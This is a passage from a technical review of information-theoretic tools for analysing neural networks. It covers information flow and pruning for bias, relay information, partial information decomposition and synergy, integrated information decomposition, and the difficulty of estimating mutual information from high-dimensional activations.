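- MNIST digits, where the network had to separate 4s and 9s from 5s and 8s, and the attribute was whether the digit was odd or even. The network had five hidden layers of six neurons.

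For the artificial and census data, they estimated the information by training a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, to predict each message from the activations. If the classifier is right with probability a on new examples, and both values of the message are equally common, then by Fano's inequality the activations carry at least 1 − H(a) bits of information about the message, where H(a) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability a. An accuracy of 90% implies at least 0.53 bits.

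To get the conditional information, they subtracted the estimate for S from the estimate for S and the neuron together. Both estimates are lower bounds, but their difference is neither a lower nor an upper bound. The difference was sometimes negative because adding an uninformative neuron made the classifier worse, and they replaced negative values with zero. For the digits, they used a faster estimate based on correlations.

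They then removed one connection at a time and measured the change in accuracy and bias, where bias is the information the output gives about the attribute. The table shows the correlation between a connection's flow and the change after removing it. A negative correlation means that removing connections with more flow tended to reduce accuracy or bias more.

| Network | Label flow and accuracy, first to last layer | Attribute flow and bias, first to last layer |
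|---|---|---|
| Artificial data | −0.35, −0.20 | −0.47, −0.03 |
| Census, small | −0.77, −0.11 | −0.52, −0.18 |
| Census, larger | −0.57, −0.51, −0.04 | −0.62, −0.48, −0.10 |
| Digits (after the first hidden layer) | −0.12, −0.19, −0.11, −0.02, +0.03 | −0.04, −0.09, −0.04, +0.03, +0.12 |

In the first layer of the small census network, flow accounts for about 59% of the variance in lost accuracy. In every final layer, the relationship between flow and lost accuracy is weak. Venkatesh and colleagues attribute this to the two output neurons, which both encode the same yes-or-no answer, so cutting a connection to one leaves the other intact. In the digit network, flow never accounts for more than 4% of the variance. They suggest that single connections matter little in a network this large. But it has only 30 hidden neurons, so the method may work poorly on modern models, which are far larger.

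Weights may also explain part of the correlation. The flow assigned to a connection is proportional to its weight, and removing a large weight usually changes more than removing a small one. The paper doesn't compare its ranking with one based on weights alone.

A second experiment is more convincing because it also ranked whole neurons, without using the weights. The team gradually reduced the outgoing weights of the neurons with the most attribute flow relative to label flow. They did the same for individual connections and for whole paths through the network. On the artificial data, bias fell by almost 10 percentage points, while accuracy fell by about 2 points. When they reversed the ranking, bias rose and accuracy eventually fell. In the small census network, choosing neurons or connections at random gave results between those of the two rankings. Flow was therefore useful for deciding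 what to prune, even though it only roughly predicted the effect of removing a single connection.

The results depended heavily on the estimation method. On the artificial data, where the label depends on the features in a nonlinear way, a linear classifier did very poorly and the correlation-based estimate gave erratic results. A nonlinear classifier worked, but training and analysing the 100 networks, each with only three hidden neurons, took more than 11 hours.

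### Flow without effect, and effect without flow

The same paper gives two counterexamples to any general link between flow and the effect of an intervention. In the first, a neuron's activation is strongly correlated with the protected attribute, but all its outgoing weights are zero. The neuron can have a large flow even though removing it changes nothing. The weighted version correctly gives its outgoing connections a flow of zero. In the second, a neuron with a similarly correlated activation sends it to another neuron whose outgoing weights are zero. The connection between them still has a positive weighted flow, but intervening on it has no effect.

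In the second example, one neuron carries M, which is 0 or 1, and another carries an independent variable W. A ReLU neuron in the next layer adds them and produces the output. When W is 0, the output equals M. When W is below −1, the output is 0 whatever M is, so W acts as a gate. But W has no M-information flow, because it gives no information about M, whether or not M is already known.

For example, suppose M is a fair coin flip and W is 0 or −2 with equal probability. The output then carries 0.31 bits of information about M. Removing the neuron that carries W leaves the gate permanently open, which raises this to the full 1 bit. If M were a protected attribute, someone who pruned this neuron because it carried no attribute flow would make the network more biased.

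### Relay information

Hintze and Adami (2023), in *Detecting Information Relays in Deep Neural Networks*, look for a group of hidden neurons that passes a chosen piece of information from the input to the output. They divide the hidden layer into a candidate set R and the remaining neurons, Q. Their measure uses the correct label and the network's answer:

Relay information = I(label; answer | Q) − I(label; answer | Q, R)

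The complete hidden layer determines the answer, so the second term is zero with exact activations. This leaves only the information that the label and the answer share once the neurons outside R are known. When a single digit is studied, yes-or-no variables for that digit replace the label and the answer.

Relay information treats copies differently from M-information flow. If two neurons both hold M and the network outputs M, each neuron has an M-information flow of 1 bit. The pair has 1 bit of relay information, but each neuron alone has 0 because the other copy already provides the bit.

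They tested the method on MNIST with two networks, each with 20 hidden neurons. One was an ordinary network. They built the other by training ten small networks with two hidden neurons to recognise one digit each, then joining them without further training. The correct answer is known for the joined network because each digit has its own pair of neurons. They reduced every hidden activation to two levels before calculating entropies.

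Checking every subset of a group of 20 neurons takes about a million evaluations. Their greedy search starts with all the neurons in R and repeatedly removes the one that contributes least until one is left, which takes only 210 evaluations. When they compared it with an exhaustive search, fewer than 0.9% of the sets had at least as much information as the one the greedy search found.

In the joined network, the method correctly identified the pairs, apart from some noise. One neuron also appeared to relay information about the digit 1, but removing it made no difference. In the ordinary network, the information was spread over many neurons without a clear pattern.

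They then set groups of hidden neurons to zero and measured the effect on each digit. A regression with relay information and group size as predictors explained at least 75% of the variance in the joined network and at least 45% in the ordinary one. Relay information was the stronger predictor. This relationship is closer than most in the pruning study, but the networks had only one hidden layer, so the answer depended directly on the removed neurons. Setting a neuron to zero is also an imperfect way to remove it. A neuron whose activation is always 1 carries no information, but changing it to 0 can still alter the answer.

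The formula also seems to have a problem. Hintze and Adami say that removing one of two redundant neurons leaves the information unchanged, and that a set can never have more information than a larger set that contains it. Both claims are true of the ordinary mutual information between a set and the answer, which they use in their proof, but not of relay information as published. With two copies of M, moving one from R to Q reduces the relay information from 1 bit to 0. In the gate example, the neuron carrying M has 0.5 bits by itself, while the pair has only 0.31. The search can still work, as it did on the joined network, but these cases make its results for redundant neurons hard to interpret.

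Hintze and Adami report that any modules in the ordinary network would overlap heavily. They also report that the greedy search can fail when different sets hold the same information, and that exploring every alternative would take much longer. For 20 neurons, the greedy search takes about 30 seconds and the exhaustive one about 24 hours. They estimate that the greedy search could handle 1,000 neurons in 24 hours, assuming each evaluation takes no longer than it does now.

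### Larger networks

No published work seems to have applied M-information flow or relay information to a large network. The closest test is in *Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability* (Safaai, Landau and colleagues, 2026), which studied three image classifiers, ResNet-18, VGG-16 and MobileNetV2, trained on photographs in 100 classes. The paper measured individual channels, which are groups of neurons that apply the same filter at different places in the image. It estimated each channel's task information from the channel's correlation with the margin by which the correct class outscored the others. It also measured how strongly each channel responded to its input and how much it overlapped with other channels in its layer.

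In the trained networks, a channel's task information was almost unrelated to how strongly it responded to the input. When the team pruned many channels at once, scores based on input response and overlap preserved more accuracy than scores based on task information. The gap between the best score of each kind was 6.6 to 10.1 percentage points, averaged over different amounts of pruning. In VGG-16, however, ranking by weight size worked better than either, which shows why the earlier pruning study needed a comparison with weight size.

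Safaai and colleagues also removed 2,720 channels one at a time. When removing a channel did more than trivial damage, replacing it with an estimate from eight others helped in 84.3% of cases and typically repaired about two-thirds of the damage. A channel can therefore carry a lot of information about the task without being necessary. They caution that their information values are approximations based on normal distributions. They also considered channels only singly or in small groups, so they did not test the full subset definition.

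Research on language models has mostly used other methods. *Information Flow Routes* (2024) traces how much each token's vector contributes to later ones, but it doesn't specify a message, so, like TE, it doesn't show what the information is about. *InversionView* (2024) infers what an activation encodes, and uses this to propose routes for particular digits in an addition task. Interventions confirmed the routes, and no activation outside them accounted for more than 5.92% of the total effect.

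The results for social bias are less encouraging. *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) trained classifiers to detect stereotypes from activations, and they were about 73% accurate in GPT-2 Small and 80% in Llama 3.2 1B. But setting the most important neurons to zero barely reduced the models' bias.

The choice of variable may be part of the problem. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026) examined methods that attribute bias to particular attention heads. For a fixed prompt, the unfairness label had a correlation of 0.95 with whether the text mentioned a protected group, so a head that only detects the mention would appear to carry information about unfairness. Ablating the heads that these methods selected did not reduce the rate of unfair answers.

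## Measuring the combination of inputs: synergy

Modification was the last of the three operations to get a proper measure. Measuring it requires separating the information a component produces by combining its inputs from the information it merely passes on. Ordinary mutual information can't separate the two, so transfer entropy (TE) is 1 bit both when a component copies its source and when it computes the XOR of the source and its own past.

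Separable information, the 2008 total that turned negative where gliders collided, detected the combination of inputs only indirectly. *Towards a Synergy-based Approach to Measuring Information Modification* (Lizier, Flecker and Williams, 2013) suggests that it worked because outcomes that the separate sources fail to predict are likely to depend on several of them together. The paper proposes measuring this joint contribution, called synergy, directly.

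### Three equations and four unknowns

The definition of synergy comes from partial information decomposition (PID), which Williams and Beer (2010) introduced in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*. For two sources, X₁ and X₂, and a target Y, PID has four parts: redundancy R, the unique information of each source, U₁ and U₂, and synergy S. They must satisfy three equations:

- I(X₁;Y) = R + U₁
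- I(X₂;Y) = R + U₂
- I(X₁,X₂;Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

We can calculate the quantities on the left from the data, but three equations don't determine four unknowns. Researchers have to choose a rule for calculating one of the parts, usually redundancy, and can then solve for the other three.

The XOR of two fair coin flips has 1 bit of synergy under any rule that doesn't allow negative parts. Neither flip alone gives any information about the XOR, so R, U₁ and U₂ are all 0.

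The equations don't determine the synergy for the AND of two fair coin flips. The output has 0.811 bits of entropy, and each input alone gives 0.311 bits about it, so the synergy S must equal the redundancy R plus 0.189 bits. R can be anything from 0 to 0.311 bits. If R is 0, each input has 0.311 bits of unique information and the synergy is 0.189 bits. If R is 0.311 bits, there is no unique information and the synergy is 0.5 bits.

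The data do determine the difference S − R, which researchers had long used as a measure of synergy under the name interaction information. Williams and Beer show that this difference can be 0 even when both synergy and redundancy are present, as in one of their examples, where each is half a bit. With three sources, the corresponding quantity is +1 bit both when the target is the XOR of three random bits and when all three sources are copies of the target.

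### Rules for redundancy

Williams and Beer's own rule, I_min, looks at each value of the target separately. It calculates how much each source reduces the surprise of that value, takes the smallest reduction, and averages the results:

I_min = Σ p(y) min over i of I(Y=y; Xᵢ), where I(Y=y; Xᵢ) = Σ p(xᵢ|y) log₂ [p(y|xᵢ) / p(y)]

Minimum mutual information (MMI), a simpler rule due to Adam Barrett, averages first and then takes the minimum:

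R = min [I(X₁;Y), I(X₂;Y)]

Under MMI, the less informative source never has any unique information, and synergy is whatever the two sources together add to the better one.

MMI and I_min can give different results. Suppose a target has three equally likely values, and one source is 1 only for the second value while the other is 1 only for the third. Each source carries 0.918 bits about the target, and together they carry 1.585. MMI counts all 0.918 bits as redundant, which leaves no unique information and 0.667 bits of synergy. I_min gives 0.585 bits of redundancy, 0.333 bits of unique information for each source, and 0.333 bits of synergy. The I_min result seems closer to the truth, since each source identifies one value that the other can't.

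The rule by Bertschinger and colleagues starts from unique information instead. The unique information of X₁ is the smallest value of I(Y;X₁|X₂) across all joint distributions that keep each source's relationship to the target as it is in the data but let the relationship between the two sources vary. Griffith and Koch independently arrived at the same decomposition by starting from a measure of synergy, according to *A Comparison of Partial Information Decompositions*.

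Rebbin, Down and colleagues (2025), in *Translating Measures onto Mechanisms*, a review for neuroscientists, compare seven rules on the AND gate. Four of them agree:

| Rule | Redundancy | Unique, each input | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| I_min, MMI, Bertschinger et al., I_proj | 0.311 | 0 | 0.5 |
| I_ccs | 0.104 | 0.208 | 0.292 |
| I_sx | 0.123 | 0.189 | 0.311 |
| I_pm | 0.561 | −0.25 | 0.75 |

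The synergy of this very simple gate therefore ranges from 0.292 to 0.75 bits, depending on the rule.

### The copy problem

The first four rules' agreement on the AND gate doesn't make them interchangeable. Suppose two components each hold an independent random bit and keep it for one step. The sources are the two current bits, and the target is the joint next state, which is the same two bits, so the components haven't combined anything.

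Each source gives 1 bit of information about the pair, and together they give 2. MMI redundancy is the smaller of the two individual values, which here are both 1 bit. That leaves no unique information, so the remaining bit must be synergy. I_min gives the same result, because either source raises the probability of the correct pair from 1/4 to 1/2. Both rules count this information as redundant, even though the sources inform about different bits, because they compare only the amounts.

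Bertschinger and colleagues' rule gives two unique bits, with no redundancy and no synergy. Here the first source always equals the target's first bit, and the second source always equals its second bit. This fixes the entire joint distribution, so the rule has nothing to minimise over, and I(Y;X₁|X₂) is 1 bit.

Harder, Salge and Polani made the intuitive answer a requirement in *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012). Their identity axiom states that when the target is the pair of sources, the redundancy must equal the mutual information between the sources, which is 0 for independent bits.

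Williams and Beer had required any redundancy measure to meet three conditions: the order of the sources does not matter, the redundancy of a single source equals its mutual information with the target, and adding a source never increases redundancy. They also wanted every part of the decomposition to be non-negative. *Reconsidering unique information* (2014) proves that no measure can satisfy all four conditions and the identity axiom.

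The conflict appears with three sources. Let the sources be two independent random bits, A and B, and their XOR, C, and let the target be all three bits together. Any two of the bits determine the third, so the target is equivalent to any two of the sources, which are independent of each other. By the identity axiom, no two sources share any information about the target. Each source gives 1 bit, so together they should give 3 separate bits, but the target has an entropy of only 2 bits. Some part of the decomposition must therefore be −1 bit or lower.

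Every rule has a drawback. I_min and MMI violate the identity axiom. Bertschinger and colleagues' decomposition satisfies it but works for only two sources, though each can be a large group of variables. Other rules allow some parts of the decomposition to be negative.

The identity axiom isn't obviously right either. If the two remembered bits are both 0, both sources rule out the pair 1-1, so in this sense they provide some of the same information. But a measure that assigns one bit of synergy to two components that never interact is seriously flawed for finding where a network combines its inputs.

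### Synergy in cellular automata

In 2013, Lizier, Flecker and Williams defined modified information as all the information in a component's next state that no single source provides, counting the component's own past as a source. With just one other source, active information storage (AIS) is the past's unique information plus the redundancy, and modification is the synergy already included in transfer entropy (TE). Modification is therefore part of transfer rather than a third quantity alongside storage and transfer. An earlier attempt treated transfer and modification as mutually exclusive and counted only the synergy among all three sources of a cell (its own past and its two neighbours), and it did not identify collisions well. The 2013 definition also includes synergy between any two of these sources.

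They calculated the average for several elementary rules with I_min, using 100 runs of 200 cells over 200 steps:

| Rule | Behaviour | Modified information, 16 past steps | Modified information, 1 past step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | Chaotic | 0.551 | 0.691 |
| 22 | Chaotic | 0.747 | 0.916 |
| 30 | Chaotic | 0.811 | 0.812 |
| 54 | Complex | 0.292 | 0.860 |
| 110 | Complex | 0.298 | 0.899 |

The complex rules have much less modification than the chaotic ones when measured with a long history, but about as much when measured with a history of one step. With only one step, regular patterns that a longer history would predict look like interactions. A short history can make storage look like modification, just as it can make storage look like transfer.

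High average synergy is also a poor sign of useful computation, since rule 110, which can carry out any computation, has less than half as much as rule 22. A local map would be more informative, because it would show whether synergy occurs where gliders collide. Lizier and colleagues could not make one because I_min has no well-behaved value for a single observation. For the OR of two nearly fair coin flips, for example, the local redundancy of the inputs 0 and 1 is −0.585 bits if that combination is very slightly more common than 1 and 0, and +0.415 bits if it is very slightly less common. They therefore gave modification a better definition in the 2013 paper but could not check it on the collisions that had motivated it.

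*Pointwise Partial Information Decomposition using the Specificity and Ambiguity Lattices* (2018) later proposed a decomposition that starts from single observations.

### Synergy in a growing neural culture

*Quantifying Information Modification in Developing Neural Networks via Partial Information Decomposition* (Wibral, Finn and colleagues, 2017) applied the new definition to living neurons. Other researchers had grown a culture of about 50,000 cells from the brains of rat embryos and recorded it with a grid of 59 electrodes. Wibral and colleagues used one recording from each of the first five weeks and 16 of the electrodes, which gave 240 ordered pairs.

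For each pair, the target was whether the first electrode registered a spike in a given 8-millisecond window. The sources were the recent past of each electrode, each reduced to three yes-or-no values covering 72 milliseconds. They chose Bertschinger and colleagues' rule, partly because it never infers synergy from each source's separate relationship with the target.

Neurons in such a culture start out unconnected, then form connections, and eventually fire together in bursts that spread across the whole culture. The recordings contained 0, 0, 7, 50 and 73 of these bursts in successive weeks. In the decomposition, most of the information in the first two weeks was unique to the electrode's own past. Synergy and redundancy grew once the bursts began, and redundancy dominated in the last two weeks.

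This is reasonable evidence that the measure behaves sensibly, but it comes from one culture whose development was already known. The values are also shares of very small totals. In the first two weeks, the two pasts together gave less than a thousandth of a bit for nearly all pairs. Wibral and colleagues compared the shares between weeks but did not test them against surrogate data. (Surrogate data is data shuffled or shifted to destroy a dependence.)

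The late fall in the share of synergy doesn't mean that the neurons became less able to combine inputs. Once they all fire together, their inputs are nearly identical, and there is little left to combine. Wibral and colleagues stress that synergy depends on the inputs as well as the mechanism, and they illustrate this with logic gates:

- An XOR gate with two fair random inputs has 1 bit of synergy. If one input is 1 three-quarters of the time, synergy falls to 0.811 bits, and the other input has 0.189 bits of unique information. If one input is always 0, there is no synergy at all, and the gate simply copies the other input.
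- An AND gate with fair independent inputs has 0.5 bits of synergy. If its inputs agree three-quarters of the time, synergy falls to 0.406 bits, and redundancy rises from 0.311 to 0.549.

A component that can combine inputs may therefore show no synergy on a particular dataset. Wibral and colleagues suggest measuring its capacity instead, by finding the inputs that maximise its synergy, but they leave open how practical this is. The definition also excludes anything a component generates at random, since neither the component's past nor its inputs can explain it.

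*The serotonergic psychedelic N,N-dipropyltryptamine alters information-processing dynamics* measures modification as synergy in the same way, again in cultured neurons.

### Sixteen parts for two components

PID allows only one target. In the copy problem, it treats the two next states as a single target, so it shows which source the information comes from but not which component it goes to. Mediano and colleagues (2019) extended PID to several targets with integrated information decomposition (ΦID). *Towards an extended taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition* (Mediano, Rosas and colleagues, 2021) developed ΦID.

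ΦID applies the four categories to the past and again to the future, which gives sixteen combinations, called atoms. For example, information that is unique to component 1 in the past and redundant in the future has been copied to component 2. The sixteen atoms add up to the mutual information between the joint past and the joint future. Standard information measures and PID provide only fifteen equations, so ΦID needs an extra rule for information that is redundant in both the past and the future.

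Mediano and colleagues sort the atoms into six groups:

| Group | Change from past to future |
|---|---|
| Storage | Redundant, unique or synergistic information that stays as it was |
| Transfer | Unique to one component, then unique to the other |
| Copy | Unique, then redundant |
| Erasure | Redundant, then unique |
| Downward causation | Synergistic, then unique or redundant |
| Upward causation | Unique or redundant, then synergistic |

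The atom that is synergistic in both the past and the future is called persistent synergy. An example is two bits that take new random values at each step, except that their parity (whether the number of 1s is odd or even) stays the same. Neither bit's past helps to predict the next value of either bit, even when the other's past is known, so AIS and TE are both 0. But the joint past gives 1 bit of information about the joint future, the parity, and all of it is persistent synergy, a form of storage that the older measures don't detect.

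ΦID also divides TE into four atoms, only one of which belongs to the transfer group. In recordings of 40 healthy people, TE was higher from breathing to heart rate than in the opposite direction, as in earlier studies. Mediano and colleagues found that this difference came mainly from information that was synergistic in the past and unique to the heart in the future. The transfer atom did not differ significantly between the two directions.

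### Independent memories that count as synergy

ΦID has the same difficulty with redundancy as PID. The 2021 paper mainly used a version of the I_ccs rule and repeated its analyses with MMI. *Toward a unified taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition* (Mediano, Rosas and colleagues, 2025) adopts MMI. This raises the question of how much persistent synergy MMI assigns to two components that store information without interacting.

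The following answer follows from the definitions and is not a result from those papers. If two independent processes have identical statistics, and each one's current state gives *a* bits about its own next state and none about the other's, then their joint current state gives 2*a* bits about their joint next state.

1. Neither component predicts the other, so no information about a single component's future is redundant between the two pasts. The same is true with past and future exchanged.
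2. Each component's past gives *a* bits about the joint future. MMI takes the smaller of these two equal values and calls *a* bits redundant. By step 1, none of this can go to a single component's future, so all of it goes from redundant to synergistic. Exchanging past and future gives another *a* bits from synergistic to redundant.
3. Each component's own storage gives *a* bits that are unique to it in both the past and the future.
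4. Component 1's past gives only *a* bits about the joint future in total, but steps 2 and 3 have already assigned it 2*a*. The atom from unique to synergistic must therefore be −*a*. The same happens for component 2 and for the two reverse atoms.
5. The atoms so far contain four values of *a* and four of −*a*, which add up to 0. Persistent synergy must supply the whole total, 2*a*.

The full set of atoms is:

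| Past ↓ / Future → | Redundant | Unique to 1 | Unique to 2 | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 0 | 0 | 0 | *a* |
| Unique to 1 | 0 | *a* | 0 | −*a* |
| Unique to 2 | 0 | 0 | *a* | −*a* |
| Synergistic | *a* | −*a* | −*a* | 2*a* |

As a check, the bottom row sums to *a*, the synergy that ordinary PID with MMI gives for the joint future. For two remembered bits, *a* is 1 bit, as found earlier.

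Suppose each process is autoregressive, meaning its next value is a fixed multiple of the current one plus fresh noise. If the multiple is 0.8 and the noise is normally distributed, successive values have a correlation of 0.8, so *a* = −½ log₂(1 − 0.8²) = 0.737 bits. Two such processes have 1.474 bits of persistent synergy, although neither affects the other. Two independent bits that never change have 2 bits of persistent synergy, twice as much as the parity example, where the information does exist only in the pair.

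Pure storage can therefore register as synergy. This results from the redundancy rule, not the sixteen-part scheme. Suppose a rule assigns redundancy *r* to the two pasts about the joint future, and *s* to the two futures about the joint past. The same steps then give a persistent synergy of *r* + *s*. MMI sets both to *a*. A rule that sets both to 0 would give no persistent synergy, leaving only the two unique stored parts. If the processes store different amounts, the persistent synergy under MMI is twice the smaller amount.

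Mediano and colleagues acknowledge that ΦID inherits the need to choose a redundancy rule, and in 2021 they noted that no single rule was generally accepted. Their 2021 examples gave the same results with both rules, but the problem remains for independent memories.

Revised integrated information, a quantity from the 2021 paper, handles this case correctly. It starts with the information the joint past gives about the joint future, subtracts each component's AIS, and adds back the atom that is redundant in both past and future. For the two independent processes, this is 2*a* − *a* − *a* + 0 = 0. The persistent synergy is still in the sum, but the negative atoms cancel it. A report of persistent synergy alone omits this cancellation, so it should also include each component's AIS.

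### From a synergy value to a mechanism

Rebbin and colleagues ask what measures like these can tell us about a mechanism. They associate synergy with computation, where several inputs jointly determine an output, and redundancy with communication, where one part sends the same information to many others. They illustrate this with two systems of seven binary variables. The system built from XOR gates can take 64 of the 128 possible joint states, while the one built from copies can take only two.

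The association is loose, as their own AND example shows. If we choose one of the gate's inputs as the target, and the other input and the output as the sources, every rule in their comparison gives some synergy, 0.189 bits in most cases, even though the target input was a coin flip and nothing combined to produce it. Rebbin and colleagues recommend choosing sources and targets that match the direction of cause and effect, and using TE to find that direction if it's unknown. Relying on TE for this is risky, because more than half the links inferred with pairwise TE in Tehrani-Saleh and Adami's evolved circuits were false.

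High synergy can also accompany unhelpful behaviour. The review describes networks of binary units that researchers evolved to be as synergistic as possible. These networks took about as long to settle into a pattern as randomly updating networks, and they responded strongly to small changes, like the chaotic cellular automata. The review argues that a working system also needs redundancy to withstand noise.

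The scale of measurement matters too. In electrode recordings from the visual cortex of macaques, synergy was stronger within columns of neurons than between them, so it fell with distance. Another study found that synergy rose with distance in brain scans, where each measured point covers 100,000 to a million neurons. Results for neurons in artificial networks may therefore not carry over to attention heads or layers.

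Another obstacle is that the number of parts grows rapidly with the number of sources. PID has 4 parts for two sources, 18 for three and 166 for four. For eight sources, Williams and Beer put the number above 5 × 10²². ΦID squares these numbers, so three components have 324 parts. Rebbin and colleagues consider a full decomposition infeasible for more than eight variables. In practice, researchers usually analyse two sources at a time or combine many variables into each source. A pairwise analysis misses information that requires three sources, such as the XOR of three bits. Summary measures such as O-information can handle hundreds of variables, but they give only the balance between redundancy and synergy.

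Rebbin and colleagues report that most redundancy rules correlate strongly on real neural data, which is reassuring for comparisons between regions or conditions. This agreement doesn't help if all the rules in a study share a bias, as I_min and MMI do in the copy problem. Too little data can also create apparent synergy, and the problem is worse for continuous activations.

They conclude that interventions seem necessary to separate real mechanisms from effects of measurement. The two kinds of persistent synergy above show how an intervention could do this. In a pair of independent memories, flipping one bit changes only that component's next state. In the parity example, flipping one bit leaves each component's next value as random as before but reverses the parity of the pair.

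## Estimating the measures from high-dimensional continuous activations

In most of the examples so far, the probabilities were known. With a trained network, an experimenter must estimate the information from a sample of activations. As Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman explain in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025), information is a nonlinear function of the probabilities, so even unbiased estimates of the probabilities give a biased estimate of the information.

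### Counting in bins

The simplest method sorts each variable into bins, counts how often each pair of bins occurs, and uses the observed frequencies as if they were the true probabilities. This plug-in estimate is usually too high. Chance makes some pairs more common than others, and the formula for mutual information treats this unevenness as dependence. For two independent variables with B₁ and B₂ bins and N samples, the average error is roughly:

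False information = (B₁ − 1)(B₂ − 1) / 2N nats

A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms and equals about 1.44 bits. With 30 bins for each variable and 1,000 samples, the formula gives 0.42 nats of false information, or about 0.61 bits. This is too low, because the formula assumes several samples for each pair of bins, and here 900 pairs share 1,000 samples. A direct calculation for equally likely bins gives about 0.71 bits. For comparison, the average transfer entropies given earlier for cellular automata were all below 0.2 bits.

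With 100,000 samples, the error falls to 0.006 bits, so binning works well enough for two single neurons. It fails for groups of neurons because the number of bins grows exponentially with the number of neurons. If each activation spans a range three times as wide as the finest detail in its distribution, a rule from Abdelaleem and colleagues implies that 20 activations need many more than 3²⁰ (about 3.5 billion) samples. They put the practical limit of traditional methods at around ten dimensions across both variables.

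### Nearest neighbours

The KSG estimator, named after Alexander Kraskov, Harald Stögbauer and Peter Grassberger, replaces fixed bins with distances between samples. For each sample, it finds the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour, using both variables. It then counts how many samples lie within that distance on X alone (n₁) and on Y alone (n₂). If X and Y are closely related, samples that are close on one are also close on the other, and both counts stay small. The estimate, in nats, is:

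I(X;Y) = ψ(k) + ψ(N) − average of [ψ(n₁ + 1) + ψ(n₂ + 1)]

Here ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. Increasing k makes the estimates steadier but loses finer detail.

The formula's estimate cannot exceed ψ(N) − ψ(k), which is 8.6 bits with k = 3 and 1,000 samples. If Y is an exact copy of a continuous X, every sample has n₁ = n₂ = k − 1, so the estimate equals this limit even though the true information is infinite. In high dimensions, the nearest neighbour is often almost as far away as a typical sample, so the counts no longer describe the distribution close to each point.

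### Gaussian formulas

If all the variables are jointly normal, the information depends only on their correlations. One finds the direction in X and the direction in Y that correlate most strongly, then the next pair, and so on. With correlations ρ₁, ρ₂, …, the information is:

I(X;Y) = −½ Σ log₂(1 − ρᵢ²)

Ten pairs, each with a correlation of 0.65, give about 4 bits in total. This method needs far less data than counting, but it still needs many more samples than dimensions. For independent variables with d₁ and d₂ dimensions, it reports roughly d₁d₂/(2N) nats of information from N samples, although the true value is zero. With 100,000 inputs, two unrelated layers of 4,096 units would therefore appear to share more than 120 bits. With 8,192 inputs or fewer, some combination of units in one layer matches a combination in the other perfectly by chance, and the estimate becomes infinite.

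The formula can also be badly wrong even with unlimited data. It gives 0 bits for a zero-mean normal variable X and its square, because they are uncorrelated, and infinity for two copies of a coin flip, which share 1 bit. When Abdelaleem's team passed ten hidden variables through random nonlinear networks to produce 500-dimensional data, the estimate kept rising as they included more pairs of directions.

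Strong correlations also create a numerical problem. Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* that when the correlation ρ is close to 1, a tiny error in ρ greatly changes the mutual information. If ρ falls short of 1 by only 10⁻⁶, roughly the rounding error of 32-bit numbers, the mutual information is about 9.5 bits, and rounding error obscures any higher value.

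### Neural estimators

Neural estimators train a second network to measure the dependence. In one family, called variational, this network is a critic T that gives each pair of values a score. MINE (mutual information neural estimation) trains the critic to make the right-hand side of this inequality as large as possible:

I(X;Y) ≥ average of T over real pairs − ln(average of eᵀ over mismatched pairs)

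A mismatched pair takes x from one input and y from another. With exact averages, the two sides are equal when T is the logarithm of p(x,y)/[p(x)p(y)] plus any constant. With a finite sample, the second average depends on a few mismatched pairs with very high scores. Samples often miss these pairs, so the estimate varies a lot and can exceed the true mutual information. The SMILE variant limits the scores in the second term to a fixed range.

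InfoNCE gives steadier estimates, but the batch size limits how large they can be. It takes a batch of B real pairs and, for each x, compares the score T of its own y with the scores of all B values of y. Each x contributes ln(eᵀ / average eᵀ), where the numerator uses the real pair and the average is over all B values of y. Since the average includes the real pair, it is at least 1/B times the numerator, so the contribution cannot exceed ln B. A batch of 128 therefore gives at most 7 bits, and a batch of 1,024 gives at most 10. Raising the limit by one bit requires doubling the batch, which quadruples the number of pairs to score.

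Generative estimators learn the distribution itself. MINDE, for example, uses a diffusion network, which learns to remove noise from X both with and without Y as an input. The more Y helps, the more the two sets of predictions differ, and adding up the squared differences over all noise levels gives the mutual information. The estimates aren't capped at ln B, but MINDE has to start from a small amount of noise. Foresti and colleagues show that for two normal variables with a correlation of 1 − 10⁻⁹, which share about 14 bits, this initial noise removes much of the information.

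### How much a sample can certify

McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved that these limits are not only due to poor methods. If a method gives a lower bound on the information that is correct with high probability for every distribution, then the bound it gives from N samples cannot be larger than the order of ln N.

*Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) gives a version with explicit probabilities. If the bound is correct with probability at least 1 − δ for every distribution, then it is at most ln N with probability at least 1 − 4δ. A million samples can therefore certify about 20 bits, while 100 bits would take about 10³⁰ samples.

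An example shows why the limit grows only logarithmically. Suppose someone draws a list of 100 million pairs from a distribution with infinite information, then generates data by picking pairs from the list at random. Data generated this way can carry at most log₂ 10⁸ = 26.6 bits. In 1,000 samples, there is only about a 0.5% chance that any pair appears twice, and without a repeat the data look like samples from the original distribution. A lower bound that is valid for both distributions must therefore almost always stay below 26.6 bits.

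An estimate can exceed ln N, but the theorem shows that nobody can certify such an estimate from the data alone. The theorem doesn't apply to bounds that assume a particular kind of distribution, such as a normal one, and it doesn't rule out certifying small amounts of information. Foresti and colleagues make the stronger claim that no estimate can exceed ln N if the estimator assumes nothing about the distribution. This seems too strong, because an uncertified estimate can be any number. In one of their own tests, MINDE recovered about 144 of 185 bits from 100,000 samples, although the logarithm of the sample size is only 16.6 bits. This was possible because the data were smooth and normally distributed, which suits a diffusion network.

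### Why conditional measures are harder

Active information storage (AIS) and transfer entropy (TE) are computed over histories, so each additional past step adds dimensions. With B possible next states, P target histories and S source histories, a plug-in estimate of TE from N observations contains roughly (B − 1)(S − 1)P/(2N) nats of false information. For example, if two neurons have five levels each and the histories are two steps long, each neuron has 25 possible histories, and 10,000 observations give about 0.12 nats (0.17 bits) of false transfer.

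With ten levels instead of five, the formula gives 6.4 bits, although the next state has at most 3.3 bits of entropy. The formula fails because there are 10,000 possible joint histories and only 10,000 observations. Many histories occur only once, so the state that followed each one looks fully determined.

One can also calculate TE as a difference:

TE = I(next state; both pasts) − I(next state; target's past)

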